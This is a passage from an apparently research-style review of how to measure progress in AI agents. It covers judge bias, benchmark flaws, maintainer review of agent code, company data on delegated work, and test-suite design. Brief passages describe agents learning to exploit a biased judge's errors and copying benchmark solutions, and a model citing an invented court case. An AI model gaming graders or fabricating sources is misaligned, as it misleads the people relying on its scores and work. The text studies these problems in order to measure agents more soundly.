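Judges also have biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured longer answers, or changed their ranking when the answers came in a different order. When measuring self-improvement, the most worrying bias is self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for it with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". It compares how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

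Several model judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own outputs. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so on programming tasks, but such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts there were correct. On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

Simple safeguards against this bias seem weak. In the medical experiments of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges favoured their own answers with or without a rubric, and disclosing which model had written an answer changed the bias by only about 8%. The size of the bias also varies with the task. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges favoured its own family most, but here GPT-5's preference was the weakest.

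Self-preference mainly distorts comparisons between different models. If a developer improves the scaffold around one model, a judge from the same family favours both versions, and a constant bias shrinks the measured gain. Self-preference becomes dangerous when the agent is trained on such a judge's feedback, because it can learn in each round what the judge wrongly accepts. Pombal and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, and the GPT-4-judged writing task in the 2024 experiment was vulnerable to it.

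A judge can also give credit to empty outputs, as *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports of its own judge. The benchmark now sends suspicious scores to a second judge from another model family. The second judge can only cancel credit, so it cannot restore credit that the first judge wrongly denied.

### Faults of standard benchmarks

Standard benchmarks have errors too. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. If correct answers to those questions never scored, a true gain of 10 points would show as about 9.4. Strict matching of answers causes similar losses. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format made scores 5.3% too low. Corrections can also change rankings, as *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) notes of an audit of benchmarks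 that test how well systems turn questions into database queries.

The audit by Wang and colleagues covers both families of benchmark:

| Field | Tasks with a major flaw |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agentic tasks and tool use | 20.6% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |

Agentic tasks do worse than mathematics but better than science and medicine. The comparison probably makes agentic tasks look better than they are, because the auditing agent read only the task materials for this table. When it could also read recorded attempts, it found more major flaws in nearly every benchmark it checked both ways.

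When measuring gains, the number of flaws in a benchmark matters less than whether their effect varies from agent to agent. A wrong answer key affects every model's score in much the same way. Liu points out that a question-answering benchmark compares an answer with a reference once, whereas an agent's behaviour can affect whether the grader runs, what input it receives and what the log records. Without an audit, a large gain on an agentic benchmark is therefore less trustworthy than an equal gain on a clean set of short questions.

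Contamination weakens that advantage, because it can raise scores on both kinds of test and is hard to detect on short ones. A model that has memorized the answer to a multiple-choice question gives the same letter as one that works it out. An agent that copies a solution usually leaves a record of where it looked, so Luo and colleagues could count the cases. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every coding leaderboard publish such checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

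## Results from real work

An audit can show that an agent really passed its test, but not that anybody would use the result, because a test covers only what its author thought to check. To find that out, a person who knows the work has to judge whether the result is usable as a whole. This holistic grading is slow and expensive, so the samples are small. But AI companies have begun to publish figures on what agents do for their own staff, and economists have begun to count what programmers release.

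### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same attempts with tests and by code review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories and passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. Reviewers then read the code as maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would and found none of it ready to use as it stood. The code often did its main job, but it came with too few tests, broke the formatting rules or was hard to read.

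METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix these problems in code that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would take. The agent's usefulness was therefore somewhere between what the success rates of zero and 38% suggest. With so few tasks, the true share of acceptable code could still be 10% or more.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison of fixes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 fixes from three projects, which The Decoder lists as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

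That figure accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and used the results as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of those and 35% of the agents' passing fixes, the agents' adjusted rate would be 50%. LeadDev reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of passing fixes, depending on the model.

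The maintainers' reasons were poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to solve the intended problem. SWE-bench's tests were not designed to measure code quality, but the other two problems are plain errors that the tests missed.

Newer models did not clearly narrow the gap. Merge rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, according to daily.dev, whose summary adds that the maintainers' verdicts may also have improved more slowly than the scores did. The evidence for slower improvement is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, but it matters more for measuring gains:

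| Share of passing code that maintainers accept | Pass rate | Usable code | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 20 | 50% |
| a constant 50% | 40% to 60% | 20% to 30% | 10 | 50% |
| falls from 55% to 45% | 40% to 60% | 22% to 27% | 5 | 23% |

(The numbers are invented.) A constant rejection rate halves the gain in points but does not change the relative gain. Relative progress looks faster than it is only when the rejection rate changes.

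The agents in this study also had only one try, whereas a person whose fix gets a critical review can revise it and submit it again. For this reason METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do, and some of the complaints, such as those about formatting, look easy to correct after one round of comments.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Nobody chose the tasks for a test in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November. It covers work that the company's researchers handed to coding agents in the course of their jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

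| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 100% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 169% | 25% |

Agents therefore made large gains in real work as well as on benchmarks, but their success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded on their own 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). That 54-point difference is more than twice the gain from March to October.

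An AI agent, not a person, classified the sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, according to an earlier report it published under the same title in September. Leaving these out can change the success rate a lot. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 57%, but it would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks had failed. The human times are also estimates. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not match.

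"Without intervention" is a strict standard. In the six months to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. Counting these assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate in that band. The unassisted rate excludes them, even though a researcher who types one sentence to steer an agent back on course has still saved most of a day.

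The harder problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, with success rates fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agent had not improved. That would be about half the rise in the two-to-four-hour band. A similar shift may have happened, because the September report shows monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

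An agent's success rate can also fall or stay flat while the agent improves, because people give harder work to an agent they trust. In a report on its coding agent Codex, OpenAI describes users moving to longer and more difficult tasks as the agent improved. By May 2026, more than 70% of them had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. It is unclear whether the agent's improvement or the harder tasks had the larger effect in OpenAI's data.

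Google's figures sound much less impressive. One finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that AI has brought no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Another is that some parts of the work are getting automated while humans remain involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

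That leaves about 12% of Google's changes made without human help, against OpenAI's 46% and 35%. These percentages are hardly comparable, because OpenAI counts delegated tasks of a certain length and Google counts changes to code. The 88% also includes both changes that needed one hint and changes that a programmer mostly rewrote. If engineers went from rewriting half of each of these changes to giving one hint, they would save a lot of work, but the figure would stay at 88%.

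### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam used the two companies' data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts badly overestimate agents. He converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR time horizons and compared these with horizons for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

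Naam also gives a benchmark-derived horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. By his account, a researcher at OpenAI who wants the agent to succeed alone four times out of five can give it tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, while the benchmark-based estimate is between six and seven hours.

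As a rough check, a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two published October success rates with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it requires extrapolating far below two hours. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.

Doing this for March as well is more revealing:

| Horizon from OpenAI's figures | March | October | Growth |
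|---|---|---|---|
| at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The results at 80% success fit that claim. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months reported for the frontier on METR's tasks but far from a standstill. Two points per curve are very thin evidence, and a change in the mix of tasks would also alter the curves. Still, how slow the growth looks seems to depend heavily on the choice of 80%.

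An 80% success rate may be so hard to reach partly because some real tasks are impossible for anyone, for example because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, are supposed to be solvable. (Naam answers an objection about impossible tasks in an addendum.) If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with METR's usual slope, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, so accounting for it reduces a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

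How "human time" is defined could matter as much. METR's times come largely from skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's own small comparison. If the estimates for OpenAI's tasks are for a researcher who knows the systems, 12 minutes of that researcher's time would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours for an outsider. Otherwise, the correction would be smaller or zero.

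The measurements also differ in what counts as success and in which models do the work. Nobody can intervene in a METR attempt, so an agent can recover from a mistake that a watching researcher would have corrected at once. Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 compare the best model anywhere with whichever models the staff used, so 33 and 41 are fairer. Even those ratios rely on predicted rather than measured horizons, in a range where METR has few long tasks.

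Hopeless tasks and outsiders' times would together account for a factor of 25 or more, nearly the whole gap with OpenAI, but no one has measured either in the companies' data. Naam's practical point still holds, whether the cause is the agent or the work. A manager who sees a benchmark horizon of several hours and gives an agent several hours of unsupervised work will be disappointed more often than the benchmark predicts.

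Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic and calls on the company to publish more. METR saw such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gap at Anthropic is smaller.

### Work that needs judgment

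METR's usual tasks have results that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with results that a computer can't check, such as whether a research question is worth asking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two findings from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

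The usual explanation is again that developers can train models most easily where a program can check the answer. Training is much harder when success is hard to define or takes months to show, as with the choice of a research direction. If this is right, agentic benchmarks with automatic graders test agents on the kind of work where training helps most.

A score of zero is a poor measure of progress, though, because the evaluations may have gone from hopeless to nearly useful within a year. Scoring arguments is a better test of progress, since a model can approach human performance gradually.

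*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

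*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields including animation, architecture and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than 11 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Manus, initially the best agent, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

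| Test | Early best score | Later score | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 47.6% | 83.0% | 35.4 | 74% | 68% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | 2.5% | 3.75% | 1.25 | 50% | 1.3% |

The rise on the freelance projects, from six to nine, could be luck, and it covers a shorter period. All these scores predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, and current agents probably do better on both tests.

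Human grading alone doesn't produce low scores, because people grade both tests. The bigger difference is in the tasks. *GDPval* supplies a clear brief and the necessary files, and most of its deliverables are documents, slides or spreadsheets. A freelance project often requires many files that fit together, in formats such as 3D models and video, where an agent has trouble seeing its own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' phrase "complex real-world tasks" covers both tests, but progress on one is very weak evidence of progress on the other.

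*GDPval*'s percentage counts ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. A model can also win a comparison with unusable work, such as a legal brief that is better than a professional's on most points but cites an invented court case.

### More code and slightly more software

Agents that write good code faster should lead to more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

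The two studies cover different stages of the work, so this result does not necessarily conflict with maintainers turning down half of an agent's fixes. METR's maintainers saw the raw output of an agent working alone, while at the firm a developer worked with the AI and could repair its code before anyone merged it. Reversal is also a lenient test, since people usually reverse a change because it broke something, and clumsy code can stay in place for years. The order to double output further complicates the result, because a developer can meet such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which would not raise the share of reversals.

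Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further downstream. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how so much activity can lead to so few extra releases. If coding makes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

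$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

With 180% more activity, k is 2.8, and the formula gives 30% more releases if coding is about 36% of the work and the rest is design, review, testing and talking to users. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation assumes that extra activity means finished code, which is doubtful, but it shows that gains in coding can be real even if releases rise only a little. A benchmark can therefore measure coding accurately and still be a poor guide to how much software a company ships.

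OpenAI's September report also argues that, in research, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort and hold back the rest of the work. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

Epoch AI tried to measure output by the size of changes instead of their number. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work came to more than 24 hours of unaided effort. Splitting a change into pieces wouldn't inflate this measure as easily as it inflates a count. Padding a change with unnecessary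 code might, because the models estimate how long the code would take to write, regardless of its value.

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems if the participants cooperate. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower between February and June 2025, while SWE-bench scores were rising fast. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the following February METR (2026) called the results unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from the tools were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit.

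METR has since tried a design in which everyone gets AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't choose an easier task or refuse to work without AI, which removes the two biases that affect OpenAI's figures and METR's earlier experiment. But a computer can measure running time exactly, so the pilot tests agents on the kind of task they do best.

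## What a test suite for agent progress needs

The companies' data on real work cover a mix of tasks that changes from month to month. Most benchmarks keep their tasks fixed but draw them from a narrow range. A suite for measuring progress should give both versions of an agent the same tasks, and those tasks should resemble work that somebody wants done. The evidence so far points to seven requirements:

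| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of work | a gain in programming looks like a gain in everything | experts to write and grade the tasks |
| A spread of difficulty | scores get stuck near 0% or 100% | some tasks tell little about today's agents |
| Partial credit as well as completion | progress on unfinished tasks doesn't show | subgoals or rubrics for every task |
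| Repeated runs | luck | computing, in proportion to the runs |
| Fixed budgets | extra attempts look like extra ability | slow but capable agents run out of budget |
| Hidden tasks | developers train on the test | outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Regular renewal | saturation and leaks | new tasks, and reruns of old agents on them |

### Many kinds of work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It used a government database of occupations to define 23 job families and 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers. GPT-5 labelled 10,288 tasks, sampled from the 72,342 in 43 benchmarks, with the job families and skills each task involved. In a check of 90 tasks, its agreement with two human annotators was about 90%.

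The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute the imbalance to the fact that programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can check the result.

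Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden a test suite's coverage. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover only 2 of the 23 job families, while GDPval's 220 tasks cover 11. All 43 benchmarks together cover 13, and even that overstates coverage, because a family counts as covered if it has a single task.

The mix of tasks in a suite affects the average gain it measures. Suppose 60% of the tasks are programming, and a new version of an agent gains 20 points on those and 2 points on everything else. The average gain is 12.8 points. If programming were instead one of eight equally weighted kinds of work, the same agent's average gain would be 4.25 points.

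It isn't obvious that a test suite should weight all kinds of work equally. Weighting by employment would count a lot of physical work, and neither method accounts for the fact that an agent that programs well can also automate parts of accounting or science. Reporting results separately for each kind of work would let readers apply their own weights. The main expense would be adding fields such as management, where goals are often unclear and experts would have to judge the results.

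### Harder tasks that still work

A benchmark author usually writes a scenario and then works out which tool calls would solve it. Keren and colleagues reversed the order in their method, TASTE, which produced the harder customer service tasks mentioned earlier:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls, choosing each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could solve a plausible request, and the verdicts update the statistical model.
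2. A clustering program takes 2,000 of these sequences and picks 50 or 114 that differ from each other.
3. A language model writes a customer's request and the database records to go with each sequence.
4. A verifier agent attempts the task with scrambled and incomplete hints from the solution. If it fails, the program writes the task again.
5. A language model makes the task harder. The customer becomes vague or gets details wrong, and the database gains decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. The program then checks the task again.

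The table shows the share of tasks that four agents solved on τ²-Bench and on the new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer.

| Agent | Retail, old | Retail, new | Airline, old | Airline, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 44% | 72% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 54% | 72% | 64% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 47% | 47% | 49% | 41% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored near the ceiling on the old retail test but lost 33 and 44 points on the new version, while DeepSeek lost none and overtook Gemini. Gemini and Claude both scored 72% on the old airline test, so a developer who switched from one to the other would have seen no change. On the new version they were 30 points apart, which is too large a gap to be chance with 50 tasks.

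Some of this may be specific to Gemini, whose models wrote the new tasks, checked them and made them harder. Gemini's harder versions of airline and retail tasks lowered success rates by 36% to 55%, while GPT-5.2's lowered them by 16% to 37%. The tasks themselves seem sound, since Keren and colleagues read all 15 that no agent had solved and found that each could be done.

Building all 278 tasks cost $725, or about $2.60 each. It would make sense to keep the easier version of each task as well, so that both weak and strong agents have tasks they can complete. Sequence length offers another way to adjust difficulty, since success on the longer half of the tasks was 30% lower on average. The method also worked on AppWorld, but it needs a fixed set of tools and a final state that a program can check, so it could not produce a good test of negotiation or management.

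### Realistic conditions

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, written by 20 AI researchers, practitioners and software developers. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, each adding features to the code from the previous stage. If the result meets less than 60% of the criteria, a language model playing the user explains what is missing and the agent tries again. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens.

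GPT-5.2 got the highest average score, 56.5%. It reached the 60% mark 28.1% of the time with at most one round of feedback, and 53.1% of the time with two. The tasks are realistic but not very diverse, because 109 of the 138 involve games, websites or other code.

*AgencyBench* also shows why a suite needs fixed budgets. GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher than Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 44.3%, but it used 3.4 million tokens per scenario and Grok used 1.2 million. It is unclear how much of that lead would remain if both models had the same limit. The scaffold made an even larger difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 50.8% on ten scenarios with the scaffold Li and colleagues built and 71.3% with Anthropic's own. A suite for comparing models should give them all the same scaffold. A suite for comparing agents should treat the model and scaffold as one product and limit the total cost of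 each attempt, including retries. Reporting results at two or three limits would be fairer to slow agents than using only one.

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 437 tasks based on requests from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Kaggle. In one, the agent must find China's annual GDP figures, forecast the 2023 value and calculate the error. In another, it must name an anime series from a description that is partly wrong. GPT-5 succeeded on 46% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37%. All these models are now well behind the best, and current agents would probably score much higher on both benchmarks.

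To find out what realism costs an agent, Xi and colleagues removed one complication at a time from some of the tasks:

| Complication | GPT-5 without it | GPT-5 with it | Gemini 2.5 Pro without it | Gemini 2.5 Pro with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information is in a file, among irrelevant material | 61.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| The agent has to find a suitable tool | 53.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
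| The request contains false memories | 48.2% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

Every complication lowered both scores, but none changed GPT-5's lead over Gemini by more than five points. Two models are weak evidence, but this suggests that realism may matter more for predicting how useful an agent is than for measuring how much better it is than another.

Some realistic tasks can be graded simply. Every answer in *AgentGym2* is a number or a short string, much as in HotpotQA, and an LLM judge agreed with people on 98.9% of them. This format excludes tasks that produce a document or a program.

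### Credit for unfinished work

An agent can improve a good deal before it finishes anything. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a measure called progress rate to show such improvement. For most tasks, they split the goal into K subgoals, and the progress rate after t steps is

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if the state after step i meets subgoal k and 0 if it doesn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that stops with a clean egg in its hand gets 75%.

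On a text-adventure test called Jericho, one model's progress rate improved while its success rate did not. *AgentGen* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on automatically generated planning tasks. The model's success rate on Jericho was 0% before and after, but its progress rate rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. (The comparison is inexact because the earlier score comes from a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions.) The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved on both measures, from 10% to 15% in success and from 31.5% to 38.1% in progress, so the smaller model's gain was probably real, although it still finished no games.

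Partial credit can also reward useless work. On WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, GPT-4 had a progress rate of 76.5% and a success rate of 39.0%. Lemur-70b's progress rate was nearly as high, at 71.8%, but its success rate was only 11.6%. The progress rate measures how closely the agent's choice matches the request, so a shirt in the right colour but the wrong size earns most of the points, even though the customer will return it.

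The formula also scores an agent by the best state it has reached, so an agent that cleans the egg and then throws it away still gets 75%. Ma and colleagues found that progress rates correlated above 0.95 with human ratings on every task they checked, but the raters were four of their own team, who judged progress rather than usefulness.

Subgoals also take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues labelled them by hand and had to edit about 5% of the problems so that each had only one valid sequence of subgoals. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses short grading notes as subgoals and has an LLM judge check them, which saves writing a separate program for each benchmark. One of its measures takes the best progress in k attempts, so comparing two versions of an agent requires using the same k for both.

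Rubrics like those in *AgencyBench* extend partial credit to products such as games and reports. Partial credit can change how models compare. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 both reached the 60% mark 28.1% of the time, but their average scores were 56.5% and 38.6%. A suite should publish both the completion rate and the average score, with the completion rate as the main result. Rubrics should also mark some criteria as essential, so that a legal brief that cites an invented court case gets no credit for clear headings.

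### Agents that learn

Zhou and colleagues asked specifically for a benchmark designed for agents that learn. Such a test has to measure the agent before and after it gains experience, both on new tasks that the experience should help with and on old tasks that it might harm. It also needs a control, because practice of any kind may help a little. With invented numbers:

| | Before | After relevant practice | After equal but irrelevant practice |
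|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40% | 52% | 45% |
| Old tasks | 60% | 53% | 59% |

The agent gained 12 points on new tasks, but any practice would have produced 5 of those points, and the agent lost 7 points on tasks it used to handle. A single before-and-after comparison on new tasks would show only the 12-point gain.

Researchers have built many such benchmarks since 2024. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists several, including LifelongAgentBench, which gives agents a sequence of related tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs and measures what they carry over from one task to the next. In SkillFlow, agents start with no stored skills, record new ones after each task and reuse them later. StuLife simulates university life from enrolment onwards. SEA-Eval tracks token use as well as success, since an agent may learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

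*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) argues that LifelongAgentBench tests named skills that a strong model may already have. Its own tasks depend on facts that no model could know in advance. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and odd formats, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

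Each agent does every task twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once without. The measure of learning is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. This is the gap closed, with experience as the change. Averaged over six fields, the best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt.

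Special memory systems mostly did worse than keeping the history. With GPT-5.4, the history alone closed 20.1% of the gap at $18 per run, while ACE, the playbook method, closed 8.6% at $63. ACE's earlier gains on AppWorld were measured against an agent with no playbook. A benchmark for learning should therefore also include the simplest form of memory as a baseline.

*MC-EvoBench* (2026) shows what can go wrong without a no-experience control. It gives Minecraft agents different kinds of earlier experience, resets the world and measures the share of stages they complete on a later task:

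| Later task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood species | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience beat unrelated experience on all three tasks, but it never beat no experience at all. Without the no-experience condition, the results would have looked like learning. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so the exact numbers mean little.

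Other results are more encouraging. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of each of five agents through the same series of machine learning problems, with the same data and time. One copy kept its memory and the other started afresh each time. Keeping memory helped all five agents find better solutions sooner. *AhaBench* (2026) also keeps the later test fixed and varies what comes before it. Solving earlier mysteries helped agents with a new one, but less than guidance did.

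Few of these designs retest agents on earlier tasks. *PATH-Bench* (2026) does, tracking how performance on chosen tasks changes as agents go through a controlled sequence of experience. It tested eight agents, all built on the same model, on programming and tool use. Immediate gains often did not last, and later experience could change them. A test that ends right after training would miss these changes.

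### One design in numbers

A suite with 8 kinds of work and 25 tasks in each has 200 tasks. Running each task 5 times takes 1,000 runs for each version of an agent. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of about $1.84 per run, testing one version would cost around $1,800, though tasks that take people days to complete would cost far more.

With one run on each of its 200 tasks, the smallest gain the suite could reliably detect is about 9 points, assuming a fifth of the tasks change outcome between versions, some for better and some for worse. The standard error of the paired difference is then about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. To pass the usual 5% test 80% of the time, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%).

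More runs reduce only the part of this error that comes from luck. If luck contributes b and lasting differences between the versions contribute a, the smallest detectable gain with N tasks and R runs of each is roughly

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(a + \frac{b}{R}\right)}, \qquad a + b = 0.2$$

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per version | If all changes are luck | If half are luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
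| 200 | 1 | 200 | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

For the same total number of runs, adding tasks is always at least as good as repeating them. Going from 5 runs per task to 10 gains almost nothing if half the changes are lasting. But an expert may need hours to write and check a task, and a single run of each task doesn't measure reliability. Five runs per task are a reasonable compromise, since they also give pass^5. Where a program can generate sound tasks for $2.60 each, the case for more tasks and fewer repeats is stronger.

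The formula assumes that tasks are independent. Five stages of one Gomoku game are not, so they add less information than five separate tasks.

The same suite is much less sensitive when comparing kinds of work. Within one group of 25 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is 11 points if all changes are luck and 19 if half are. To test whether gains are larger on complex tasks, as Zhou and colleagues claimed, a researcher might split the suite into 100 complex and 100 simple tasks. The two gains would have to differ by about 8 to 14 points for the suite to detect the difference. If a method added 10 points to one half and 5 to the other, the difference would usually go undetected.

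Hiding tasks and replacing them makes a test suite more expensive to run. Because developers can't see the tasks, a trusted host has to run the agents. Outsiders also can't find broken tasks, though publishing each task and its trajectories when it is retired would at least let them audit it late. Yehudai and colleagues describe a general move towards "live" benchmarks, which their designers update as agents improve.

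If the organizers replace 50 of the 200 tasks each year, the other 150 link the old scores to the new ones. Running last year's best agent on the 50 new tasks takes 250 more runs. Without those runs, a fall in the average score could come from either a worse agent or harder tasks.

### Uses for accuracy and F1

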